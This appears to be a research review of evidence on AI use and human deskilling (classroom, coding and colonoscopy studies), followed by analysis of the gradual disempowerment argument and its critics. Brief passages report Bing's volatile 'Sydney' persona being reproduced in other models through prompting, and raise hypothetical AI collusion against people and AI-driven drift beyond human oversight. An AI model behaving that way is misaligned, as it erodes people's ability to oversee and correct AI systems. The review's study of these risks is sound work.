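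*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports a study with 55 participants. Those who used AI scored 89% on the programming task, compared with 69% for the others. But the AI users scored lower on a quiz straight afterwards (41%, compared with 53%), and the gap was about the same after 48 hours (39% and 52%). On one of the tasks, however, the students without AI worked nearly twice as long (11.4 minutes, compared with 5.9). They may have learned more simply because they spent longer on it, and a student who used the saved time to study might have caught up.

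A test given straight after AI use may also fail to distinguish lost skill from reduced effort. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports a series of randomised trials with 1,222 people. Participants did better with AI, then did worse without it and were more likely to give up. Someone who has just lost an assistant may know how to solve a problem but not bother. If they do equally badly a month later, lost skill is a more likely explanation.

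### Skills that fade, skills never learned and skills no longer needed

The Next Web's *Never-skilling* distinguishes deskilling, in which an expert stops practising and gets worse, from never-skilling, in which a novice never becomes good. People may also drop a skill because they no longer need it.

*Fading* is a drop in a person's skill from their own earlier level, so to detect it researchers need experts whose skill was measured before they started using AI. Whether fading is a loss for the expert depends on how often she has to work without AI. It can be a loss for her clients or patients whenever the AI is wrong or unavailable, even if she never notices it.

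*Non-acquisition* shows up as slower progress among beginners who use AI than among similar beginners who don't. The beginner loses most, and may not find out until she takes an exam or starts a new job. Her employer may gain at first because the work gets done faster, but lose later when it needs experienced people to check the AI's work. Non-acquisition is probably also harder to reverse than the loss of a skill, because people usually relearn a skill faster than they first learned it.

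*Dropping a skill* can produce the same test results as fading. If the accountant can no longer add long columns of figures by hand because she has used a spreadsheet for 20 years, her score has fallen but she has lost little. The decline would matter more if she used to notice that a client's accounts looked wrong by adding the figures herself. A test can measure the decline, but deciding whether it is a loss also requires knowing what else depended on the skill.

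### School mathematics with two chatbots

The best-known trial of whether AI use keeps people from learning a skill took place in a large Turkish high school in autumn 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutoring version that gave hints but not the answer, and some without AI.

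KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than students without AI, but scored 17% lower on the test that followed. If students without AI averaged 60 marks out of 100, those who had used the chatbot would average about 50. Students with the tutor solved 127% more practice problems correctly but did no better or worse on the test, so even a large improvement in practice is not evidence of learning.

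Students who used AI also overestimated how much they had learned, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The trial's main limitation is that students took the test in the same session as the practice, so it can't establish whether the gap would last.

*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports a longer trial in a university-style course on mathematical proof. Some of the 153 students were randomly given earlier access to an AI chatbot and AI feedback on homework. Their homework scores rose by 2.6 points, but on a midterm without AI they averaged 70.0, compared with 71.5 for the other students, which was not a significant difference. The logs covered only the course's own AI tools, so some of the comparison group may have been using ChatGPT.

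### Thirty months in a Chinese county

The longest follow-up so far is an observational study, *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026). It used 30 months of school records for 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in one county in central China. In June 2025 the students reported when they had first used AI. The researchers then compared changes over time among students who took up AI with changes among those who never did, a difference-in-differences design.

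| Outcome | Effect of taking up AI | Time to reach full size |
|---|---|---|
| Homework scores | +18% | About 6 months |
| Time per homework assignment | From 64 to 45 minutes | About 6 months |
| Monthly exams without AI | −20% | About 6 months |
| High-school entrance exam | −24% | About 2 years |
| College entrance exam | −18% | About 2 years |

Entrance exams cover several years of material, so a student who started using AI last term would still know most of it. If that explains the delay, a trial of a few weeks will miss most of the damage.

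Effects this large are hard to believe, however. A 20% fall in monthly exam scores is 1.4 SD, which would take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. Averaging scores over many subjects reduces their spread and so inflates that figure, but the fall in mathematics alone was 0.84 SD. Yet the time saved on homework was only 5% to 6% of students' weekly study time. Strömberg and colleagues suggest that students probably also used AI for smaller assignments and learned less in class because they had practised less.

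Two findings make it less likely that students took up AI because they had already lost interest in school, which would have lowered their scores anyway. Users and non-users had almost identical scores beforehand, and a fall as large as the users' was extremely rare among non-users, even in 2022 and 2023, when few students had AI. The entrance-exam estimates are weaker, because each student took those exams only once or twice and the two-year figures rest on the few who started using AI early. The study is strong evidence that unsupervised use can harm learning, but the size of the harm needs confirming elsewhere.

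*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) supports the direction of the effect without comparing students who chose to use AI with those who didn't. Instead, it compared work on mathematics problems before and after ChatGPT's release. Scores on word problems, which AI can solve, rose when students were unsupervised and fell when they were supervised. Students also finished these problems faster, but only when unsupervised. Disrupted schooling during the pandemic could also have lowered supervised scores, but it wouldn't explain why unsupervised scores rose.

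### Programmers learning a new library

Adults can fail to learn skills at work in the same way. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features using Trio, a Python code library that none of them knew. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

Anthropic, where the researchers work, reports that engineers who used AI averaged 50% on the quiz and those who did not averaged 67%, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions, which involved finding and explaining errors. The engineers without AI had practised this skill because they had run into more errors and had to fix them. People also need this skill to check code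 that AI has written.

The engineers' scores varied widely with how they used AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then questioned it until they understood it averaged 86%. Seven who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65%, and four who delegated everything averaged 39%. These groups are tiny, and the engineers chose their own approach, so the most motivated may have asked the most questions.

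With 26 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.78 SD or larger, so it may have overestimated the harm. The quiz also came minutes after the task, and an engineer who used Trio every day for a year might learn it with or without AI.

### Doctors after three months with AI

The best-known evidence of fading skills comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight possible growths. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months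 after.

Before AI was introduced, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations. After it was introduced, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 examinations done without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). If AI caused the fall, patients are worse off, because their doctors may miss growths they would once have found.

Every centre got AI, so the study had no comparison group. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, shortly after the centres introduced the AI, and they took more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 1,382 examinations in the later period, up from 795. The new patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been more rushed. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex, but had no data on how long doctors spent looking.

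The results with AI switched on make deskilling a less convincing explanation. In the later period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations. That is also below the earlier rate of 28.4%, even though trials have found that AI raises detection by about 8 points on average. The change in patients, or something else, may have lowered detection both with and without AI. The difference between 25.3% and 28.4% could also be due to chance.

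Much of the fall came from five female doctors, whose rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, which was not statistically significant. Unusually high rates tend to fall back towards the average anyway, and Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain the larger falls at the centres with the highest starting rates.

If AI did cause the decline, the doctors probably became less attentive, which is more likely than people with an average of 28 years' experience forgetting within three months what an adenoma looks like. Their attention might recover within weeks. Researchers could test this by switching the AI off for a month and seeing whether detection recovers, but they would also need centres that had not yet introduced AI. The question remains open, as *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a journal editorial, interprets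 Okumura and colleagues' colonoscopy study as a reassuring sign that doctors learn from AI.

The Polish study also shows a problem with ordinary trials of AI. A trial run only in the later period would have shown a benefit from AI, with detection rising from 22.4% without it to 25.3% with it. But if months of using AI had already made doctors worse at detection without it, some of that benefit would only be making up for the harm.

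### Creative work a month later

*When ChatGPT is gone* (2024) followed 61 college students through a seven-day experiment and tested them again 30 days after it ended. Those who used ChatGPT did better on creative tasks throughout the five days they had it. When they worked without it on day 7 and at the 30-day follow-up, their performance was back at its starting level.

The students did better with ChatGPT and returned to their starting level without it. That isn't a loss of skill, so it doesn't support the paper's conclusion that ChatGPT limits people's creativity in the long run. With about 30 people per group, though, the study could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more, so it could have missed a moderate loss or gain.

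More worryingly, ChatGPT users' ideas became more alike and stayed that way after they stopped using it. This may not apply to other kinds of writing, since the trial of student essays described below found no increase in similarity, either while students were using AI or a week later.

### Who does the thinking

AI can also leave people better at working without it. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half were allowed to use AI. That half scored 0.28 SD higher than the others on a test without AI straight afterwards, and was still 0.21 SD ahead a week later.

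Both groups spent about the same time learning, so the gain came from learning more per minute. Students allowed to use AI spent less of that time writing and more of it reading and searching. But the gain is less certain than it looks, because more students in the AI group admitted breaking the rules on the first test. Leaving out everyone who did so cuts the effect to 0.15 SD. Nobody broke the rules on the test a week later, but the effect on that test was only borderline significant (p = 0.068).

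Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 SD. Experiments may show gains on average, while the Chinese records show large losses, because many experiments used specially designed tutors and most people try to do the task when supervised. In the Chinese county, 81% of students who had used AI for more than five months finished their homework faster than the quickest students without AI, which suggests that AI was doing much of it. AI users who spent as long on homework as non-users got similar exam scores, and they had not been better students beforehand.

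The most likely explanation is that people learn when they do the thinking themselves and use AI to understand the material, and learn little when AI produces the answer. Observing how people use AI can't establish this, because students who ask for explanations may already be more motivated than those who ask for answers. Six experiments found by Contractor and Reyes provide better evidence. In each, researchers steered a randomly chosen group of an AI tool's users towards doing more of the work themselves. This raised later test scores by 0.13 to 0.78 SD in four of the experiments, including the Turkish trial. In another, written advice led students to paste fewer questions into the AI but did not improve their exam results, so reducing copying isn't always enough.

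Having to recall what they have learned seems to help people retain it. In *Do Gains from Generative AI-Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, Akgun and Toker (2026) gave all their students the same AI-assisted start, then assigned them to different kinds of practice over seven weeks. Students who had to retrieve answers from memory at intervals did better at the end than students who used AI to study however they liked.

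The effect may also depend on what someone already knows. Contractor and Reyes cite a study by Autor and colleagues in which an AI drafting tool improved the later unassisted work of senior patent lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers could tell which parts of a draft were worth learning from. If so, the same tool could improve an experienced accountant's skills but not her trainee's.

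### School rollouts

School systems are making decisions about AI before long-run evidence is available. Miami-Dade has given Google's Gemini to more than 105,000 high-school students, while New York and Los Angeles have moved to restrict AI in classrooms, according to Accelerate's *Classroom AI Is Finally Being Put to the Test* (2026). AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026) counted 52 studies with strong evidence of cause and effect, up from 20 in its previous review. Only five of the new studies of students took place in American schools.

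The best test may come from Estonia, where the national programme AI Leap offers upper-secondary students an app that asks them questions instead of giving them answers. OpenAI's *The Future Starts in This Room* describes a 12-month randomised trial with roughly 20,000 students. According to Apolitical's *AI Leap*, the first findings are due in late 2026.

Low use could hide an effect. By March 2026, 7,700 students had activated accounts, and just under half of them used the app each week. If that is typical of the trial, fewer than a fifth of its students are weekly users. An improvement of 0.2 SD among them would raise the average by only about 0.04 SD. Detecting an effect that small takes 10,000 students per group by the earlier formula, $16/d^2$. That is the whole trial, and even more students would be needed if Estonia assigned schools rather than individual students.

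A good result would also apply only to an app built to make students think. It wouldn't show that ordinary ChatGPT, which students in every group can use at home, is harmless. And if entrance-exam losses take two years to develop, a 12-month trial will end too early to measure them in full. Estonia could keep following the same students through to their final exams, but once everyone had used the app, there would be no group without it left for comparison.

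## What the evidence means for gradual disempowerment arguments

Gradual disempowerment is the idea that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. This is a claim about institutions, while studies of AI users measure what happens to individuals. A person could have plenty of friends, think independently and be good at their job, and still have no say in how their country is run.

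### The argument in six claims

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, set out the best-known version of the argument in six claims.

1. Institutions such as markets and governments broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that this will continue.
2. Two things keep institutions that way. People steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and institutions depend on human work and thought.
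3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both of these will weaken, and institutions may drift away from what people want.
4. Where institutions already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Institutions influence one another, so losses in one can cause losses in the others.
6. If many institutions drift at once, people will probably end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, perhaps permanently.

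The argument depends mostly on the second claim. A government needs the accountant's taxes and the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who could refuse its orders, so it has reasons besides elections to keep people fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live off oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. They also note that about 60% of American national income has gone to labour for over a century. That figure reflects how much the economy has depended on people, but it doesn't establish what would happen if that dependence ended, because it never has.

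The obvious objection to the fifth claim is that a healthy institution could repair a failing one. If AI took the accountant's job, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay her an income. Kulveit and colleagues reply that she would then rely on the state, which would no longer need her. Pensioners also rely on the state for income and still have plenty of political influence, but they live in countries that need everyone else's work.

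### What the argument says about companionship

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a collection of ideas, habits and values that compete to spread. Until now these could spread only through people. This limited the harm they could do, because communities with ruinous ideas tended to fail, and the ideas disappeared with them. That limit would weaken if AI systems could create ideas and pass them on without people.

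In this argument, companion chatbots mainly help explain why AI will spread. Even if each conversation is worse than one with a person, AI can offer unlimited patience and affection, which few people can get from their friends. As more of social life runs through AI, avoiding it means giving up more. "Gradual Disempowerment" describes a future in which AI takes on the roles of colleagues, advisers, romantic partners and therapists, and calls this "not obviously bad in and of itself". The expected harm is that people would have less influence over how culture develops.

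The gradual disempowerment argument could hold even if chatbots make no one lonely. Suppose Replika keeps a widower cheerful and he still goes to his card club every week. If he and the other players all get their news, advice and opinions from AI, they will influence one another's thinking less. A loneliness scale wouldn't detect this, but a measure of where people get their ideas might.

The paper gives one concrete example of a cultural pattern spreading through machines. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes took on a volatile personality called Sydney. Stories about Sydney entered the training data for later models, and users found that a few lines of prompting could produce similar behaviour in other companies' models. Sydney did little harm, and much of its spread came from people writing about it, so this is weak evidence that culture could develop without people.

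### Two routes to lost influence

People could lose influence through redundancy or through weakening, and the two need different evidence.

*Redundancy* means that people stay capable but institutions no longer need them. For example, an accountant knows as much tax law as ever, but AI now does all her firm's work. She can't threaten to strike, and she pays little tax. Most of Kulveit and colleagues' argument concerns this route to disempowerment.

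*Weakening* means people become less able or less willing to steer institutions that would still respond to them. The accountant keeps her job and her vote, but she no longer talks about politics with colleagues. She accepts ChatGPT's account of what each party stands for and approves its work without checking it.

Studies of users mainly provide evidence about weakening. Even if a perfect 20-year trial found that AI had no effect on anyone's friendships, judgement or skills, redundancy could still happen. To track redundancy, researchers would need figures such as labour's share of national income or the share of tax revenue that comes from wages.

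Each route could make the other more likely. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to stop investing in skills that AI seems likely to take over, even before it can do the work. A trainee who never learns tax law for that reason is easier to replace. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote the disempowerment paper, describe a possible intermediate stage in which teams of people and AI compete with people working alone, before AI competes with people on its own. If those teams win because they are efficient, but their work doesn't reflect their human members' values, important work could drift away from human values while people still hold the jobs.

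### Ties, opinions and oversight

Weakening happens only if AI use changes people and that change reduces their influence. Trials and panels of AI users mostly test whether people change.

*Weaker ties could reduce collective action*, since people usually need others to form a union or oppose a new law. Zhao and colleagues' removal trial is the best evidence that AI assistants reduce contact with other people, but it measured contact and loneliness rather than attendance at meetings. The nearest evidence on the consequences is Olken's study of television in Javanese villages, where extra channels reduced the number of groups and attendance at meetings, but no more money went missing from road projects. Participation can therefore fall without institutions becoming measurably worse.

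Even if weaker ties reduce participation, the effect could be too small for most trials to detect. If AI use lowers contact by 0.15 SD, and each SD of contact raises participation by 0.2 SD, then participation falls by 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 SD. Detecting this takes almost 18,000 people per group by the earlier formula, $16/d^2$, and the removal trial had about 300.

*Deference could make public opinion less independent.* Experiments show that people follow AI's advice and pick up some of its errors. For this to affect politics, many people would have to take the same view from AI, and politicians would have to act on it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to save a forest from development and asks AI to draft a comment to the authorities, but the draft misstates their position. If a thousand residents did this, the letters officials read might reflect the AI's tendencies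 more than local opinion. Researchers could test for this by recording residents' views before they used AI and comparing them with the letters. Sharma and colleagues also stress that deference doesn't disempower people unless it distorts their beliefs, judgements or actions.

*Lost skills could weaken oversight.* There is good evidence that people can learn less when AI does their work, but not every lost skill matters. Sharma and colleagues give the example of navigating by the stars, which few people miss now that they have GPS. The skills that matter most for human influence are the ones people need to notice when AI is wrong.

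Even if people lose those skills, better AI can reduce errors. In the earlier example of trainee accountants, those who had practised alone got 3% of problems wrong when helped by a version of ChatGPT that was right 90% of the time. If ChatGPT were right 99% of the time, even the less skilled trainees would get only 0.42% wrong.

Mistakes that all favour the same side threaten human influence more than random mistakes do. Suppose an AI system that assesses tax returns is slightly too generous to large companies. Each decision may look reasonable, and only someone who knows what the results should look like would see the pattern. To correct it, she would also need the authority to overrule the system, which she could lose by being made redundant, even if her skill were intact.

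### Why small effects may not add up

An effect on individuals reduces the public's influence only if it persists, pushes people in the same direction and affects an institution. Multiplying a small effect by a billion users is therefore not enough to conclude that society has changed a great deal.

Suppose 50 million people vote in an election between two parties, and AI changes the votes of 2% of them, or 1 million people. If each of these voters is equally likely to switch either way, the changes almost cancel out, and one party typically gains only about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 1{,}000$ more switchers than the other. If they all switch to the same party, the gap between the parties changes by 2 million votes, or 4 percentage points, which could decide a close election.

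The timing and location of the changes matter too. If AI persuades these million voters six months before the election and half of the remaining effect wears off each month, fewer than 16,000 will still have changed their minds on election day. If they all live in districts that one party wins by a wide margin, no seat changes hands. Even a large, lasting shift towards one party doesn't necessarily mean that voters have lost influence. If the AI told them something true and important about a candidate, the result may reflect their interests better than it would have without AI.

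Small average effects aren't always reassuring, though. In a 1978 model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, each person in a crowd joins a protest only once enough others have. Suppose the first of 100 people will protest alone, the second needs one other person to have started, the third needs two, and so on. All 100 end up protesting. If the second person becomes slightly more cautious and also needs two others, the protest stops at one person, even though the crowd's average willingness to protest has hardly changed. A slight increase in someone's willingness could just as easily start a protest, so the average effect of AI on individuals is a poor guide to whether people will still act together.

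An average also gives little weight to the few users who hold power. Sharma and colleagues cite signs that members of Britain's House of Commons use AI to help write their speeches. The 650 members are too few to affect an average across a billion users, but if they came to rely on AI's judgement, this would directly affect an institution. Trials that recruit members of the public online will probably include none of them.

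### Resistance and backlash

In claims three to five, each loss makes further losses more likely. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include only this reinforcing feedback. In his view, they leave out resistance and conflict, and depict people as onlookers while their society slides towards catastrophe. His examples of resistance are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and recent strikes over AI in the creative industries. He also expects the United States, China and the European Union to follow different paths because their institutions differ, which makes a uniform worldwide decline less likely.

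Kulveit and colleagues discuss regulation, taxes on AI and cultural norms against relying on it too much. But they expect competition between companies and between states to weaken these defences, and they don't estimate how strong the competition or the defences are.

A simple model shows why the relative strength matters. Let $D$ be the share of human influence that people have already lost. Each year, existing losses cause new ones at a rate $r$, while resistance reverses them at a rate $k$. Resistance itself takes influence, so it weakens as $D$ grows:

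$$\text{yearly change in } D = D\,\big[\,r - k(1 - D)\,\big]$$

With invented values of $r = 0.3$ and $k = 0.4$, resistance succeeds as long as people have lost less than 25% of their influence. Beyond that point, the losses keep growing. If $k$ were below 0.3, resistance would fail from the start. Jedlička in effect believes $k$ is large, while Kulveit and colleagues in effect believe it is small or will shrink quickly, but neither paper measures it.

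Studies of users can help assess these arguments by showing whether people who rely on AI remain able and willing to object to it. Jedlička predicts that as AI enters close relationships, some people will become attached to it and defend it, while others will feel that it restricts their freedom and turn against it. The protests that led OpenAI to restore GPT-4o are some evidence of the first reaction. They also show that people can still organise and make a large AI company reverse a decision, although in this case they did so to keep an AI model. Jedlička bases the prediction of a backlash on an established theory of how people react to losing a freedom, rather than on studies of chatbot users.

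His historical examples are better evidence that people resist than that resistance works. He grants that machine-breaking often had little lasting effect, that a failed uprising can strengthen those in power, and that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest interrupted them. His critique makes a smooth decline less plausible, but it doesn't show that the decline would stop.

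*Memetic Capture* (2026) suggests why people might never begin to resist. Culture shapes the standards by which people judge culture, so as AI changes what people want, they may not feel that they have lost anything. A widower's grandchildren might see nothing odd in having mostly AI friends. This could happen, but the college students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study are a counterexample from social media. A majority of the TikTok users would have paid for everyone, including themselves, to lose the app. They recognised the problem while they were still using the app, and their difficulty was quitting together. This fits Kulveit and colleagues' emphasis on competitive pressure better than the idea of a loss nobody notices.

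### Who would lose influence

Other critics doubt that humanity as a whole would lose power. In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen asks when humans were ever in control. He also argues that AI systems in different countries are unlikely to collude against people, and that checks and balances will therefore survive. But the gradual disempowerment argument requires only that companies and governments each follow their own incentives, not that AI systems collude. Cowen's question about control is harder to answer. If ordinary people have never had much influence, they have less to lose. Researchers also can't measure a decline in influence without knowing how much people had at the start.

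Tom Davidson's *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that most people could lose influence, but doubts that everyone would, because some people would still own the companies and the AI systems, receive the income and decide which culture to pay for. Davidson thinks it is more likely that a few people would gain extreme power. He also points out that if AI reliably served human interests, letting it make decisions could give people more control over outcomes.

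The main disagreement is about how likely humanity is to lose control of its future even if AI does what its operators want. The paper claims this could happen, according to 80,000 Hours, which interviewed the co-author David Duvenaud. Davidson guesses that it is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI that doesn't do what people want.

Jan Kulveit replied to Davidson that formal power can become empty. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but the King now has little say in setting them or spending the money. Kulveit added that culture shapes what consumers want, so having the money to buy things doesn't guarantee control over culture. Another commenter objected that kings didn't lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. The British example supports Kulveit's claim that someone can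 keep formal power after losing real power, but it also supports Jedlička's claim that people fight over such changes.

Davidson also asked why the economy, culture and the state wouldn't keep one another working well, since they start out working fairly well. The paper's answer is that all three face the same pressure because they will all need people less. This is convincing only if AI replaces people in all three at around the same time. If it replaced accountants decades before soldiers and officials, the state would still depend on people while the economy changed, so it would have a reason and some time to protect them.

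It may make little difference to an accountant who has lost influence whether AI systems or a few hundred rich people gain it, but the distinction matters for measurement. If rich people gain it, total human influence could hold steady while most people's share collapsed, so an indicator needs to show how influence is distributed.

### Proposed indicators

Moon and Boudreaux (2026) note in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* that there is no widely accepted measure of how far human decision-making has eroded. Many easily collected figures describe how much people use AI. The website *Tracking AI Influence* gathers indicators of AI's role in society. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of national income, the share of major company decisions made mostly by AI, how common and deep relationships with AI are, and how complex laws have become.

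*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* points out that high use can mean that AI is taking over or that it is doing what people want. Two hours a day with Replika could leave the widower's opinions and friendships untouched, or could replace them. The post suggests adding user interviews and a test for rubber-stamping, in which researchers send the person overseeing an AI system some cases that the overseer should reject. For example, an accountant's firm could slip 20 faulty tax returns into the pile she reviews and count how many she approves. A comment on the post warns that overseers may spot a problem and still do nothing, perhaps because they fear legal liability, so the test should also record whether the accountant's objections change anything.

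Moon and Boudreaux propose to measure which groups can settle a decision if their members agree, and they call such groups decisive. On a committee of five people that votes by majority, any three members are decisive, so there are ten decisive trios. If AI systems take over two of the seats, only one trio is entirely human, and in three trios a single person and the two AI systems can outvote the other two people. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive groups are distributed, how small they can be and who belongs to them, with the worst case being that the same small group decides everything.

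AI can also gain influence without having a vote if it chooses which options reach the committee. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) imagines a future in which elections still take place but representatives ratify whatever algorithms recommend. The scenario has no data behind it, but it shows the weakness of counting seats, since people would still hold all of them. Researchers would also have to record who drafts the options and how often the committee rejects or rewrites them.

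*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) defines a measure for one person:

$$\text{disempowerment} = V_{\text{alone}} - \text{expected } V_t$$

Here $V_{\text{alone}}$ is how well someone could have achieved their original goals with no AI adviser, and $V_t$ is how well they are achieving those goals after relying on one until time $t$. If good advice helps them enough, the result is negative. Researchers can't observe $V_{\text{alone}}$ for someone who has used AI for years, so they would have to estimate it like any other counterfactual. The paper also leaves out changes in the goals themselves, which are the main concern of *Memetic Capture*.

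### Whether people could regain their influence

After two weeks without AI assistants, participants in the removal trial were seeing more of other people. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as a loss of influence combined with the permanent absence of any realistic way to restore it. Heavy dependence on AI does not meet this definition by itself, but the trial result is not enough to rule out irreversible losses of this kind.

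The participants had made friends and learned to work with others before ChatGPT existed, as had most of the people they turned to. When they gave up AI, they could go back to old habits. Someone who has had AI since the age of five might have no such habits and would have to learn from scratch. In 2012, more than two decades after Berlusconi's television channels had reached nearly everyone in Italy, adults who had received them early as children were still less interested in politics than those who had received them later. Television isn't AI, but this shows that giving everyone the same access later doesn't necessarily undo the effects of childhood exposure.

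The trial also left every institution as it was. An accountant who gives up ChatGPT for two weeks still works at a firm full of people who know tax law. If careers there last 40 years, equal numbers retire each year, and every new recruit has only learned to work with AI, then three-quarters of the staff can still work without it after 10 years, half after 20, and none after 40. The firm would lose the ability without any individual forgetting anything. And if the problem is that institutions no longer need people, regaining the skills wouldn't help much, because those institutions would have little reason to listen to them.

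Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making. A tax authority, for example, could have its staff process a random sample of returns without AI every year, and record results separately for those who trained before AI and those who trained with it. If both groups could still do the work well year after year, that would be much better evidence of reversibility than any two-week trial. If only those who trained before AI could, they would need to teach the others before retiring.
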